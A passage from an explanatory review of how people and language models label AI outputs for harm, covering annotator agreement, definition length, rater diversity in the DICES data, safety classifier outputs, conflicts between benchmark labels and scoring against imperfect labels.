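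The other error was reacting to alarming content without checking whether it met the definition's required elements. Two of the four people labelled a request for a convincing bomb threat as harassment, although it had no identifiable target. Merging harassment with other harms might resolve this dispute too, since the request is plainly harmful in some way. Merging would not resolve the dispute over piracy if the annotators who did not flag those questions thought they were harmless.

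Berlin and Swanda relate these errors to a review of earlier research. Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, combined 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies of word senses, speech sounds, and intonation and stress. Agreement was lower when annotators had more categories to choose from. The standardised regression coefficient, which measures the strength of the relationship from −1 to 1, was −0.28, so the relationship was fairly weak. (A table in the paper gives −0.09, but it appears to have swapped the figures for the number of categories and the number of annotators.)

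Part of this effect is arithmetic, as it is with merging. Schemes with more categories tend to have narrower ones, so the result doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues' finding on list length.

Training made a larger difference. Average agreement was 86% after intensive training, 75% after brief training and 70% with none. For word senses alone, the difference was not statistically significant, but only four of the 23 relevant results came from trained annotators. Word-sense experts agreed more often than novices, at 88% compared with 73%.

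These comparisons are between projects, and a project that trains its annotators well may also write better instructions. Bayerl and Paul did not examine the length of the instructions or labels for harm. They found that agreement averaged 86% in projects that needed labels for automatic annotation and 74% in studies of reliability. They suggest that teams keep working on agreement until it meets the standard expected in their field.

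Berlin and Swanda accept that better training would probably reduce the second error, but consider it too expensive to retrain people each time the rules change. A model can read the latest version before every decision. The comparison was not quite equal, because a model had one rule document and one conversation in front of it for each decision, while the annotators had to keep the rules for every category in mind. Giving people one category at a time, with its rules open beside the conversation, would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

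### How long definitions change models' labels

In a second experiment, six models labelled ordinary conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Each model labelled every conversation once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full rule document. Berlin and Swanda compared Claude Opus 4.6 with each of the other five models on three categories, with separate labels for intent and content, which makes 30 comparisons.

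Disagreement fell in all 30 comparisons. The largest reduction was the 57-fold one reported in the paper's abstract. GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when given the one-paragraph definition, and in 0.4 when given the full rules. The median reduction was about fivefold. Reductions for hate speech ranged from 1.5-fold to about sevenfold, which fits the idea that a short definition already covers most of that category.

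Most of the 57-fold reduction in disagreement came from conversations that had initially looked harmless. For each category, the researchers sampled 200 suspected cases and 1,000 conversations that seemed clean, then weighted the results to match real traffic. Harassment has a base rate of 0.88%, so each disagreement about a seemingly clean conversation adds about 1 to the disagreement rate per 1,000, while each disagreement about a suspected case adds only 0.044. The 200 suspected cases can therefore add at most 8.8, so more than 14 of the original 22.9 disagreements per 1,000 must have come from seemingly clean conversations. The 0.4 per 1,000 that remained after the reduction corresponds to about nine disagreements in the sample, all about suspected cases.

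Nine may still be a lot, because Berlin and Swanda mention that in one sample as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment under the full rules. If this is the same sample, the models still disagreed often about the conversations that mattered most.

The full rules helped mainly by listing exceptions, such as fiction without a real target and anger directed at the AI. Majumdar and colleagues saw a similar effect when models moderated Bluesky posts. Adding detailed rules to the label descriptions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged, and raised F1 against human labels by up to 25%. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) reports smaller gains from policies that a model expanded using web research. Average F1 rose from 0.752 to 0.792 with one model and from 0.810 to 0.831 with another. The gains were largest for violence, harassment and self-harm, and close to zero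 for sexual content, which the short definition already described well.

Small models didn't always apply the exceptions. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, GPT-5.4 Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not. Nano reacted to harmful words and missed the exceptions, much as the human annotators had with the bomb threat.

Long rules can also create new disagreements. Three of the leading models still disagreed 191 times on WildChat when given the full rules. In most of the cases the researchers checked, each model had cited a different, real passage from the rules. A racial slur in a question about history, for example, could fall under a rule about slurs or under an exception for education.

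Majumdar and colleagues found the same problem with Bluesky's rules. When one model labelled a post "rude" and another called it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better in each disagreement, and they agreed with a kappa of only 0.27.

### Whether agreement between models makes the labels better

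Berlin and Swanda conclude that models given detailed rules label more consistently and accurately than people given the same rules. Their evidence for consistency is good, at least on non-violent crime and between models. Their results do not show that long rules make people agree more, because their annotators never labelled the conversations using a short definition. The experiment on tweets by Röttger and colleagues is still the best evidence on that question.

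The researchers also developed the rules by finding passages that models interpreted differently and rewriting them. They measured agreement on other conversations, so the models' high agreement isn't circular in the way that the merging program's was in the word-sense research. But the rewriting fitted the rules to models like these. If the researchers had revised the rules wherever people disagreed, the human annotators might have done better.

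Another reason for caution is that Cisco sells AI security products. The researchers have also not released the rule documents, because they contain harmful examples, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test exactly. The researchers tested three categories, chosen partly because their boundaries overlap, and they expect smaller gains where boundaries are clearer.

Accuracy is harder to establish than consistency. Annotators can agree perfectly because they share a mistake, as the earlier calculation with overdose advice showed. Berlin and Swanda used models from three companies to reduce this risk, but they acknowledge that models of the same generation may share biases from training.

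One such bias would be to rely on the usual meaning of a word like "harassment" and pay little attention to its written definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by moving definitions between labels, so that the definition of a rally might appear under the name "march". On news reports about protests, a small open model kept to the original labels 56% of the time and followed the moved definitions 11% of the time. Training on human-labelled examples made models keep to the original labels even more often. Two models like this could agree closely without either applying the written definitions.

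The stronger models that Berlin and Swanda used seem to respond to definitions. When GPT-5.4 labelled the HarmBench conversations under definitions of non-violent crime from different sources, its labels often changed. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on six concepts and found that switching to a competing definition always changed more labels, on average, than rewording the same one. Both results make it unlikely that strong models ignore definitions altogether, but neither shows that a model follows every rule in a 300-line document.

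A model that follows bad rules perfectly will still give bad labels. The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. A model applying it to HarmBench missed 26 conversations that people had labelled as harassment, including 17 requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. The annotators were wrong by the document's standard, but Berlin and Swanda counted these cases as the model's misses and revised the rules. The revised version raised F1 against the human labels from 0.47 to 0.65, but the model still missed 48% of the conversations that people had labelled as harassment.

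## How annotators' backgrounds and values change agreement

Berlin and Swanda could rewrite their harassment rules to match the annotators because the annotators largely agreed with one another. Annotators often have no shared view for the rules to match. Two people can understand both an output and the question about it and still disagree on whether the output is acceptable.

Differences in annotators' backgrounds and values are the main reason to doubt that the lesson from word senses applies to harm. The Senseval lexicographers were trying to work out what a writer meant, and most of their disagreements were slips. People who label harm may disagree because they want different things from a chatbot.

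*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with only 36% of White raters. Merging labels could not remove this disagreement, because "safe" and "unsafe" are already the coarsest useful labels.

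### A hundred raters for each conversation

The example comes from DICES, a public dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, built to record such differences. People had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, in conversations of up to five turns, and raters judged its last reply. Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, but DICES has far more:

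| | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters recruited | 123 | 173 |
| Raters kept after quality checks | 104 | 160 |
| Ratings per conversation | 104 | 60–70 |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |
| Location of raters | US | US and India |

For the smaller set, the researchers recruited raters of different ages and ethnic groups, and everyone rated every conversation. The 16 questions covered five broad areas: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of other content policies. Raters could answer yes, no or unsure.

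Aroyo and colleagues derived each rater's overall verdict from their answers by the same rule as in BeaverTails, so a single yes made the conversation unsafe. Since one area included the promotion of brands and celebrities, a rater could make a conversation "unsafe" without thinking it dangerous. Just over 60% of the derived verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

Google's safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the raters' majority label on 34% of them. On 30% of all conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe. The experts write guidelines for raters, so a company that adopted their judgement would enforce a stricter standard than most of these raters held.

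### Disagreement between groups and within them

If backgrounds explained most of the disagreement, people from the same group would mostly agree. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *GRASP*. On the smaller set, they used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much raters agreed with others in their group and with everyone outside it.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
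|---|---|---|---|
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 |
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 |

Even in the group whose members agreed most, alpha was only 0.238. White women agreed more with raters outside their group than with each other, and so did Asian women. Hiring raters from a single background would therefore do little to make the labels consistent. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference to agreement. Some combinations of race and gender did, but the groups are small, and most of those differences are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

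The figures for men and women imply an alpha of about 0.17 for the whole pool. Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that alpha overcorrects for chance agreement here because "safe" was twice as common as "unsafe". But raw agreement was also low. Based on the shares of each verdict, two raters agreed on about 57% of conversations, compared with 48% expected by chance.

One group can also be stricter than another without its members agreeing more with each other. Homan and colleagues analyzed both sets statistically and found that, with other factors held fixed, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect on the verdicts, but combinations of the two did. They estimated, for example, that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe.

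### The overall verdict and the specific questions

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to comparing agreement on broad and narrow questions. The study used an earlier round of ratings for the 990 conversations, with 40 raters for each. The raters split almost evenly between safe and unsafe on about a quarter of the conversations. But the paper's average distance score implies that two raters differed, on average, on fewer than two of the 24 specific questions, or about 93% agreement per question.

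This doesn't show that people find narrow questions easier, because most raters probably answered no to most questions, which would make chance agreement high as well. As in the earlier example with 14 categories, a few scattered yes answers can also make raters disagree on the overall verdict. The published analyses of DICES concentrate on that verdict, but the dataset includes every rater's answer to every question, so other researchers could calculate alpha for each question.

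The same study shows that not all the disagreement reflects values. Nineteen raters took part again four months later, and 11 of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times. One did so 3,199 times, which, at 25 questions per conversation, means changing answers on at least 128 conversations. People's backgrounds don't change in four months, and their values seldom change that much.

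### Separating mistakes, unclear rules and values

A majority vote treats mistakes, unclear rules and differing values alike, though each needs a different remedy. Mistakes call for better training and unclear rules for rewriting. If values differ, someone has to decide whose view counts. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to tell the three apart from the labels alone, without asking annotators to explain themselves. The method has four steps:

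1. GPT-4o lists the words and phrases in a dataset that matter for safety, and the researchers condense them into a few hundred concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. A program marks which of the concepts appear in each text.
3. For each annotator, a simple model learns which concepts, alone or in combination, lead to the label "unsafe". It predicts "safe" unless it finds one of them.
4. The researchers compare two annotators' models and read the rules that appear in only one.

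To test the method, GPT-4o was prompted to play two annotators, "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and "Bob", who considers drugs safe. Alice's model relied on drug concepts and did not use weapon concepts, while Bob's relied on weapon concepts and did not use drug concepts. The test was easy because each difference covered a whole topic that was already in the list of concepts.

The researchers also used five language models as annotators. The simple models correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the language models' labels on two datasets, although the abstract gives the accuracy as over 80%. The BeaverTails items that the language models labelled all came from the drugs and weapons category, and each pair of language models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. The crowdworkers who built BeaverTails disagreed at a similar rate, about 18%, across all its topics.

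Oesterling and colleagues estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the data. This estimate applies a result about models on one topic to people on every topic. The models were also old or small (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters), so the rate may not hold for current models.

Oesterling and colleagues then compared each DICES rater's model with one trained on the experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because of what the user said, even when the chatbot replied safely. The researchers class this as a mistake, since the task was to judge the reply. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't clearly cover either case, so the researchers attribute these objections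 to unclear rules.

To study values, the researchers compared models trained on different groups' majority labels. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it.

But when individuals disagreed about this same behaviour, changing the subject, the researchers attributed the disagreement to an unclear rule. A ruling on whether a chatbot may change the subject would settle the label in both cases. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree on, not why, and that unclear rules and differing values are hard to separate. A person therefore has to interpret the cause. The test with Alice and Bob doesn't address this problem, because both followed explicit instructions.

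Asking raters both whether a reply breaks the written rule and whether they personally find it acceptable might better separate the causes of disagreement. Raters who agree on the first question but not the second differ in values. If they disagree on the first, the rule is unclear or someone has misread it.

### How many ratings an item needs

When people hold different views, a small panel's verdict depends heavily on who is in it. Of the 96 raters who gave a definite verdict on the lynching conversation, 61 called it unsafe. If a developer picked three of them at random, a majority would call it safe about 30% of the time. This would fall to 26% with five raters and about 8% with 25.

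These chance differences matter when a developer compares two AI models against human ratings, because another team could repeat the comparison with new raters and find the other model ahead. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated such comparisons with ratings that resembled real datasets. One simulated model answered just as the human raters did, and the other was a distorted copy of it. The researchers then checked how much data a statistical test needed to detect that the first model was better.

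Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many measures. When the measure was the average gap between a model's mean rating and the human mean, 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings each. With a fixed total number of ratings, it could work better to use fewer items and collect as many as 100 ratings for each. But when the measure was the number of items on which each model came closer to the human mean, more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

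*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), by contrast, found that when human evaluations are used to rank systems, the rankings are more stable with one rating for each document than with two ratings for half as many documents. However, it compared only one rating with two, and ranking systems doesn't require knowing precisely how opinion divides on each document.

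Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, present a method for choosing the balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item. According to a summary by The Decoder, about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the developer divides them well. Tests based on majority votes need many items, while tests of how opinions vary need many raters per item. This total is far below the 25,000 ratings in the earlier example, partly because the number needed depends on the measure and on how similar the two models are.

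Homan and colleagues' simulation also treats each rating as independent of who gave it. In practice, the same few people often label a whole batch. If they are all strict, adding more items won't correct for their strictness. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) includes a method that resamples the raters within each batch as well as the items, so the results reflect this source of error.

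### Keeping disagreement or settling the rule

Some researchers want to keep the spread of labels as information. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) base their case on three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot answers on eight factors, each from 1 to 5. The psychiatrists shared a rubric and had a 90-minute practice session, but their reliability was only 0.09 to 0.30, measured by an intraclass correlation (1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor). They disagreed more about answers on suicidal thoughts than about answers on attention disorders.

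Ratings were least reliable on whether an answer made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, and explained in interviews that a high mark required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the second gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings gives a score that matches neither expert's standard.

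Merging the five grades into two would not help, because these two psychiatrists would still disagree about nearly all of those answers if the cut-off were between 2 and 4. They would agree if it were above 4, but only because every one of those answers would then fail.

The other position is to set a rule and treat departures from it as errors, as in prescriptive labelling. Adding a line to the rubric that states whether a reminder is required would probably have brought the psychiatrists' marks much closer together. They could still disagree about good care, but the labels would no longer depend on which psychiatrist assigned them.

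There is some evidence that written guidelines improve agreement. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, annotators disagreed on about 8% of one Llama 2 model's outputs without written guidelines and about 3% with them, though by then they had also gained practice. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts used a rubric to judge whether chatbot answers were politically neutral, with an alpha of 0.72. For answers that failed, they also chose among three labels for political lean, with an alpha of 0.65. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the extra label, but the experts judged lean only on the smaller set of answers already found not to be neutral. The difference between the two alphas is therefore weak evidence of whether the finer label was harder.

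A filter has to block an output or let it through, so a company that deploys one must choose a standard. If the company writes no rule and takes a majority vote of its annotators, the standard depends on whom it happened to hire. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. Because the added rules can only make a verdict stricter, this would protect groups whose objections the majority overlooks, but it would also block more content that most people accept.

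Fine labels are useful to a developer who wants to keep disagreement because they show what people object to. Merging them before release would discard that information, so the developer should publish each annotator's original labels. An ordered scale can also show agreement that a safe-or-unsafe label would hide. For example, DisaBench's annotators ranked categories of harm almost identically but differed on how severe those categories were. But extra labels only help if people can tell them apart. The psychiatrists' ratings for the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the two scores recorded nearly the same thing.

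A developer who sets the rule can also use fine labels, as long as the guidelines define where each category begins. Coarse labels need just as much guidance. With fine labels, annotators answer specific questions, and the developer decides which answers justify blocking an output.

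## Training and testing safety classifiers on coarse and fine labels

A developer who has collected fine labels can still train a classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". Most current classifiers output one of these labels, and several add the type of harm. The safety label and the harm type need separate tests, because a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

### What current classifiers output

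In *CourtGuard* (2026), Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues tested many current classifiers and described how they ran each one. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4 output "safe" or "unsafe", and follow "unsafe" with codes from 14 categories of harm, such as privacy and hate. Google's ShieldGemma checks a text against four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal, but it doesn't name a category of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy the developer supplies instead of a fixed list. Suleymanov and colleagues gave it a policy with instructions to output a 0 or 1 and the codes of any harms.

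When a classifier gives a separate output for each policy, researchers still have to combine the outputs into one verdict. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) counted a response as unsafe if ShieldGemma's probability of a violation was above 0.5 for any of its four policies. Suleymanov and colleagues put all four policies into one prompt and took a single yes-or-no answer. In their tests, the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma had an average F1 of 0.15, while the 2-billion-parameter version had 0.42. A larger model would not normally do so much worse, so the way they ran it may be part of the reason.

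Operators have practical reasons to want the finer outputs. A site for adults might block dangerous content at a low threshold and sexual content only at a high one. A chatbot could answer a message about suicide with a helpline number but refuse to write a phishing email. *GLiGuard* mentions routing by policy and audit logs as uses for its 14 harm categories. Developers can also use categories to see which harms a classifier misses.

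### One classifier scored at both levels

In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) consider the safe-or-unsafe verdict the main goal in most applications, but they scored classifiers on both the verdict and the harm category. Their test set has 900 Polish texts, mostly answers from language models: 200 safe texts and 50 for each of Llama Guard's 14 categories. They trained several models, including HerBERT, a small Polish language model, on about 6,500 labelled texts of their own, then added about 8,000 translated from WildGuard's data and 135,000 from PolyGuard, a multilingual dataset.

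| Model | Training by the researchers | Macro F1, safe or unsafe | Macro F1, categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | None | 0.840 | 0.459 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Own data and WildGuard | 0.886 | 0.575 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Own data, WildGuard and PolyGuard | 0.938 | 0.485 |
| HerBERT | Own data and WildGuard | 0.931 | 0.513 |
| HerBERT | Own data, WildGuard and PolyGuard | 0.935 | 0.663 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | None | 0.924 | 0.363 |
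| GPT-4o-mini | None | 0.826 | 0.627 |

Every model scores lower on harm categories than on the verdict, and the models rank differently. PolyGuard-Qwen is 10 points ahead of GPT-4o-mini on the verdict but 26 points behind on categories. The scoring method explains some of this, because PolyGuard-Qwen can name several categories and the researchers kept only the first.

Most of HerBERT's category errors confuse one harm with another. With 700 harmful texts and 200 safe ones, a macro F1 of 0.935 means that it misclassified roughly 40 texts as safe or unsafe. Its category score of 0.663 suggests that it gave more than 200 texts the wrong category. Merging the harm categories would remove most of those errors, as merging related word senses did for annotators who confused them.

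Disagreement among people probably isn't the main cause of the low category scores. Three annotators reviewed the first 100 texts, with an agreement alpha of 0.92, and one annotator labelled each later text. The paper doesn't state whether the alpha covers categories or only the verdict, and the annotators started from Llama Guard's suggested labels, which would have raised their agreement. But if the alpha covers categories, the annotators agreed with each other on them far more often than any model agreed with the annotators, much as the students in ATBench outscored every model.

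Training on the PolyGuard data raised Llama Guard's verdict score but lowered its category score. One possible reason is that models had assigned the PolyGuard categories, and the researchers kept only the top-ranked one for each text. But the same data raised HerBERT's category score by 15 points, so the labels can't have been useless. Another possible reason is that the new labels conflicted with Meta's version of the categories, which Llama Guard had already learned.

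Adding a definition of each category to the prompt also had a mixed effect. When Krasnodębska and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, its verdict score rose from 0.826 to 0.859, but its category score fell from 0.627 to 0.607. GPT-4.1-mini's scores moved in the same directions.

None of this shows whether learning categories makes a classifier better at telling safe from unsafe. Testing this would require training the same model twice on the same texts, once with the categories and once with all of them merged into "unsafe". Krasnodębska and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. The BingoGuard experiment came closer, but it removed severity grades rather than categories, and this hardly changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict.

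*GLiGuard* offers indirect evidence that harm categories help. Its classifier treats a text as unsafe if it either labels the text unsafe or predicts any harm category, and this rule gave the best average F1 of those the developers tried. But this comparison tested ways to combine a trained model's outputs, so it doesn't show whether training on the categories improved the model.

### When classifiers disagree about the same response

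Indira Saravanan and Fraser studied how documents affect the safety of a model's answers. Five open models answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic, and with unrelated articles. Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard then classified each of the 6,920 responses.

Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, but 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. These figures, combined with how often each classifier flagged a response, imply that Llama Guard and WildGuard both flagged about 56% of the responses that either one flagged. For the pairs with ShieldGemma, the share was about 40%.

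The overall rates at which they flagged responses look fairly similar. The rates for particular types of question do not:

| Type of question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |
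| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| All questions | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% | 17.4% |

Random errors would not produce this pattern. ShieldGemma has no policy on fraud, which probably explains why it flagged almost none of those responses. A company worried about scams could choose the wrong classifier if it looked only at the bottom row.

The researchers treated a response as unsafe if at least two classifiers flagged it. This rule made some harms harder to label unsafe than others. ShieldGemma almost never flags fraud, so a fraudulent response had to be flagged by both other classifiers, while any two were enough for a response about assault. Because their three guard models often disagreed about the same item, Wang and colleagues had used five levels for SafeAtlas-VL instead of a majority vote.

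Nobody labelled the responses in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by hand as safe or harmful, so the kappas can't show which classifier was right. The researchers read some of the unflagged responses that correctly answered a harmful question, and thought many of them should have been flagged.

### Why benchmark labels conflict

Benchmarks labelled by people conflict with one another too. In Suleymanov and colleagues' own system, CourtGuard, one model argues that a response is harmful, another defends it, and a third gives the verdict, all with reference to a written policy. They ran the system on 1,785 items from eight benchmarks and looked into cases where its verdict differed from the label. They trace the conflicts to several causes:

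- **Different units.** ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, includes items in which the chatbot's reply is missing. The label may describe a toxic prompt, but an empty reply can't harm anyone.
- **Different purposes.** HarmBench measures whether an attack on a model succeeded, and counts only an unambiguous example of the harmful behaviour. A partly useful answer can be a failed attack there and a violation under a content policy.
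- **Different lists of categories.** BeaverTails includes controversial political topics and non-violent unethical behaviour, which other lists may leave out.
- **Borderline items.** Annotators applying the same rules may still disagree about these.

Matching one list of categories to another is difficult. Krasnodębska and colleagues found no equivalent in WildGuard's data for four of Llama Guard's categories, including non-violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined data from nine sources. Its researchers decided that translating the old labels would add too much noise, so they relabelled everything as safe or unsafe, with 15 categories for the unsafe items. They accepted a label if three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, and people settled the rest.

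Merging all the categories into "unsafe" solves the problem only when the lists cover the same harms. It doesn't help when the label describes the prompt but the classifier is judging the reply.

Suleymanov and colleagues also corrected the benchmarks. Three people reviewed items on which CourtGuard and the label differed, and changed the label only if all three accepted CourtGuard's reasoning. They changed about 14% of the labels in the samples from both BeaverTails and ToxicChat. Accuracy over all eight benchmarks rose for every classifier:

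| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard (best version) | 85.5% | 90.7% |
| WildGuard | 84.0% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.1% | 85.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.5% | 78.4% |

The other classifiers had no part in choosing which labels to review, so their gains suggest that many of the corrections were right. The comparison still favours CourtGuard, whose lead over WildGuard grew from 1.6 to 2.8 points. Nobody reviewed the items where CourtGuard had made the same mistake as the original annotators. The reviewers had also read CourtGuard's argument before deciding, but no equally careful argument for the original label.

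*HaloGuard 1.0* reviews 1,420 items on which its classifier disagreed with public benchmark labels. It attributes 51.5% of the disagreements to wrong labels and 45.6% to classifier errors, and calls the rest controversial. It judges 77% of the labels wrong where the classifier had apparently missed something harmful, but only 3% where it had apparently raised a false alarm. It concludes that annotators tend to mark borderline texts as harmful. This review has the same weakness as CourtGuard's, because it covers only the classifier's apparent errors. Checking a random sample of items on which the classifier and the label agreed would show how many mistakes they share.

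The choice of reference labels can also change which classifier scores higher. WildGuard beat gpt-oss-safeguard on the eight benchmarks, even after the corrections. On a separate set of responses to attacks, which three people had labelled under MLCommons' policy, gpt-oss-safeguard was right 91.9% of the time and WildGuard 88.5%. Suleymanov and colleagues point out that they had given gpt-oss-safeguard the same policy. The responses also differed from those in the benchmarks, so the policy may not fully explain the change in ranking.

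### Two people and a model judge

The two annotators checked 1,050 answers for Mishra and colleagues. The first marked 161 as harmful, the second marked 103, and Gemini, the model judge, marked 163. The paper calls the second annotator "stricter", meaning more reluctant to call an answer harmful. The F1 scores below follow from the published counts.

| | Raw agreement | Kappa | F1 for "harmful" |
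|---|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 92.6% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| First person and Gemini | 95.4% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Second person and Gemini | 92.6% | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The two people matched each other less closely than Gemini matched the first person, and about as closely as Gemini matched the second. Agreement between the two people therefore did not limit Gemini's score against either of them.

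Gemini's high agreement with the first person may only reflect a similar threshold for labeling an answer "harmful". All three gave the same label to 948 answers. Of the other 102, the second person disagreed with the other two on 54, the first person on 24, and Gemini on 24. In at least 45 of the 54, the second person chose "safe" and the other two chose "harmful".

Gemini marked 163 answers as harmful. If the first person's labels are correct, 25 of those are false alarms and Gemini's precision is 85%. If the second person's are correct, 69 are false alarms and its precision is 58%. A majority vote of all three can't settle whose labels are correct, because it would count Gemini's own labels, which usually match the first person's. An expert would have to label the 102 disputed answers without seeing Gemini's labels, and also check some of the 948 undisputed answers in case all three had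 made the same mistake.

Gemini labelled the whole dataset, including the test set. Training on these labels raised Llama Guard 3's F1 on the test set from 0.25 to 0.81. Mishra and colleagues attribute the low starting score to the different definitions of harm that such classifiers had learned. The higher score measures how well Llama Guard learned Gemini's definition, so it would be just as high if that definition were too broad.

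### How to read a score against imperfect labels

Suppose each output is either safe or harmful, the reference labels are right on a share r of the outputs, and a classifier matches them on a share s. If the classifier's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, its true accuracy is

(s + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

The table applies this to a classifier that matches 87% of the labels, with annotators who are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors. In the last row, an expert settles disagreements between two annotators and is right 98% of the time. The range in the last column holds whether or not the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors.

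| Source of the labels | Labels that are right | Classifier's accuracy if errors are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 90% | 96% | 77–97% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 89% | 84–90% |
| Two annotators and an expert | 98.6% | 88% | 86–88% |

The classifier's accuracy is at the bottom of each range if it repeats every mistake in the labels, and at the top if it avoids as many as its score allows. A classifier that scores 87% against one annotator's labels could therefore be much better or much worse than that annotator. If it was trained on that annotator's labels, its accuracy is likely to be nearer the bottom.

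The narrow ranges for the other two sources depend on the annotators making independent mistakes, because neither a majority vote nor an expert corrects a mistake they share. The expert sees only the outputs the annotators disagreed on, so even an infallible expert would leave uncorrected the 1% that both got wrong.

The same reasoning applies to kappa. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested chatbots in 12 South Asian languages and used GPT-4o to label their responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. GPT-4o's kappa with human labels was 0.64, and the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.67. The small gap may understate the difference between GPT-4o and a human annotator, because a senior reviewer settled the final human labels. If the 0.64 was measured against those labels, it should be compared with an annotator's kappa against the same labels, which is probably above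 0.67.

Label errors do more damage when the harm is rare. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 outputs are harmful and an annotator is right 95% of the time. The annotator flags 95 of the harmful outputs and 95 of the harmless ones. Measured against these labels, a perfect classifier has an F1 of 0.66, because 5 of its 100 flags count as false positives and the annotator's 95 false alarms count as misses.

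A single category of harm is rarer still. If the harmful outputs divide equally into five categories, and annotators answer a separate yes-or-no question about each with the same accuracy, a perfect classifier would score as follows:

| | One annotator's labels | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or not (5% of outputs) | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| One category of harm (1% of outputs) | 0.28 | 0.73 |

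Real annotators would make fewer mistakes on texts clearly unrelated to the category, so the true drop should be smaller. But labels good enough to test safe-or-unsafe verdicts may be too unreliable to test each category separately. A developer who wants scores for each category needs more annotators per output, or an expert who checks every output that anyone flagged.
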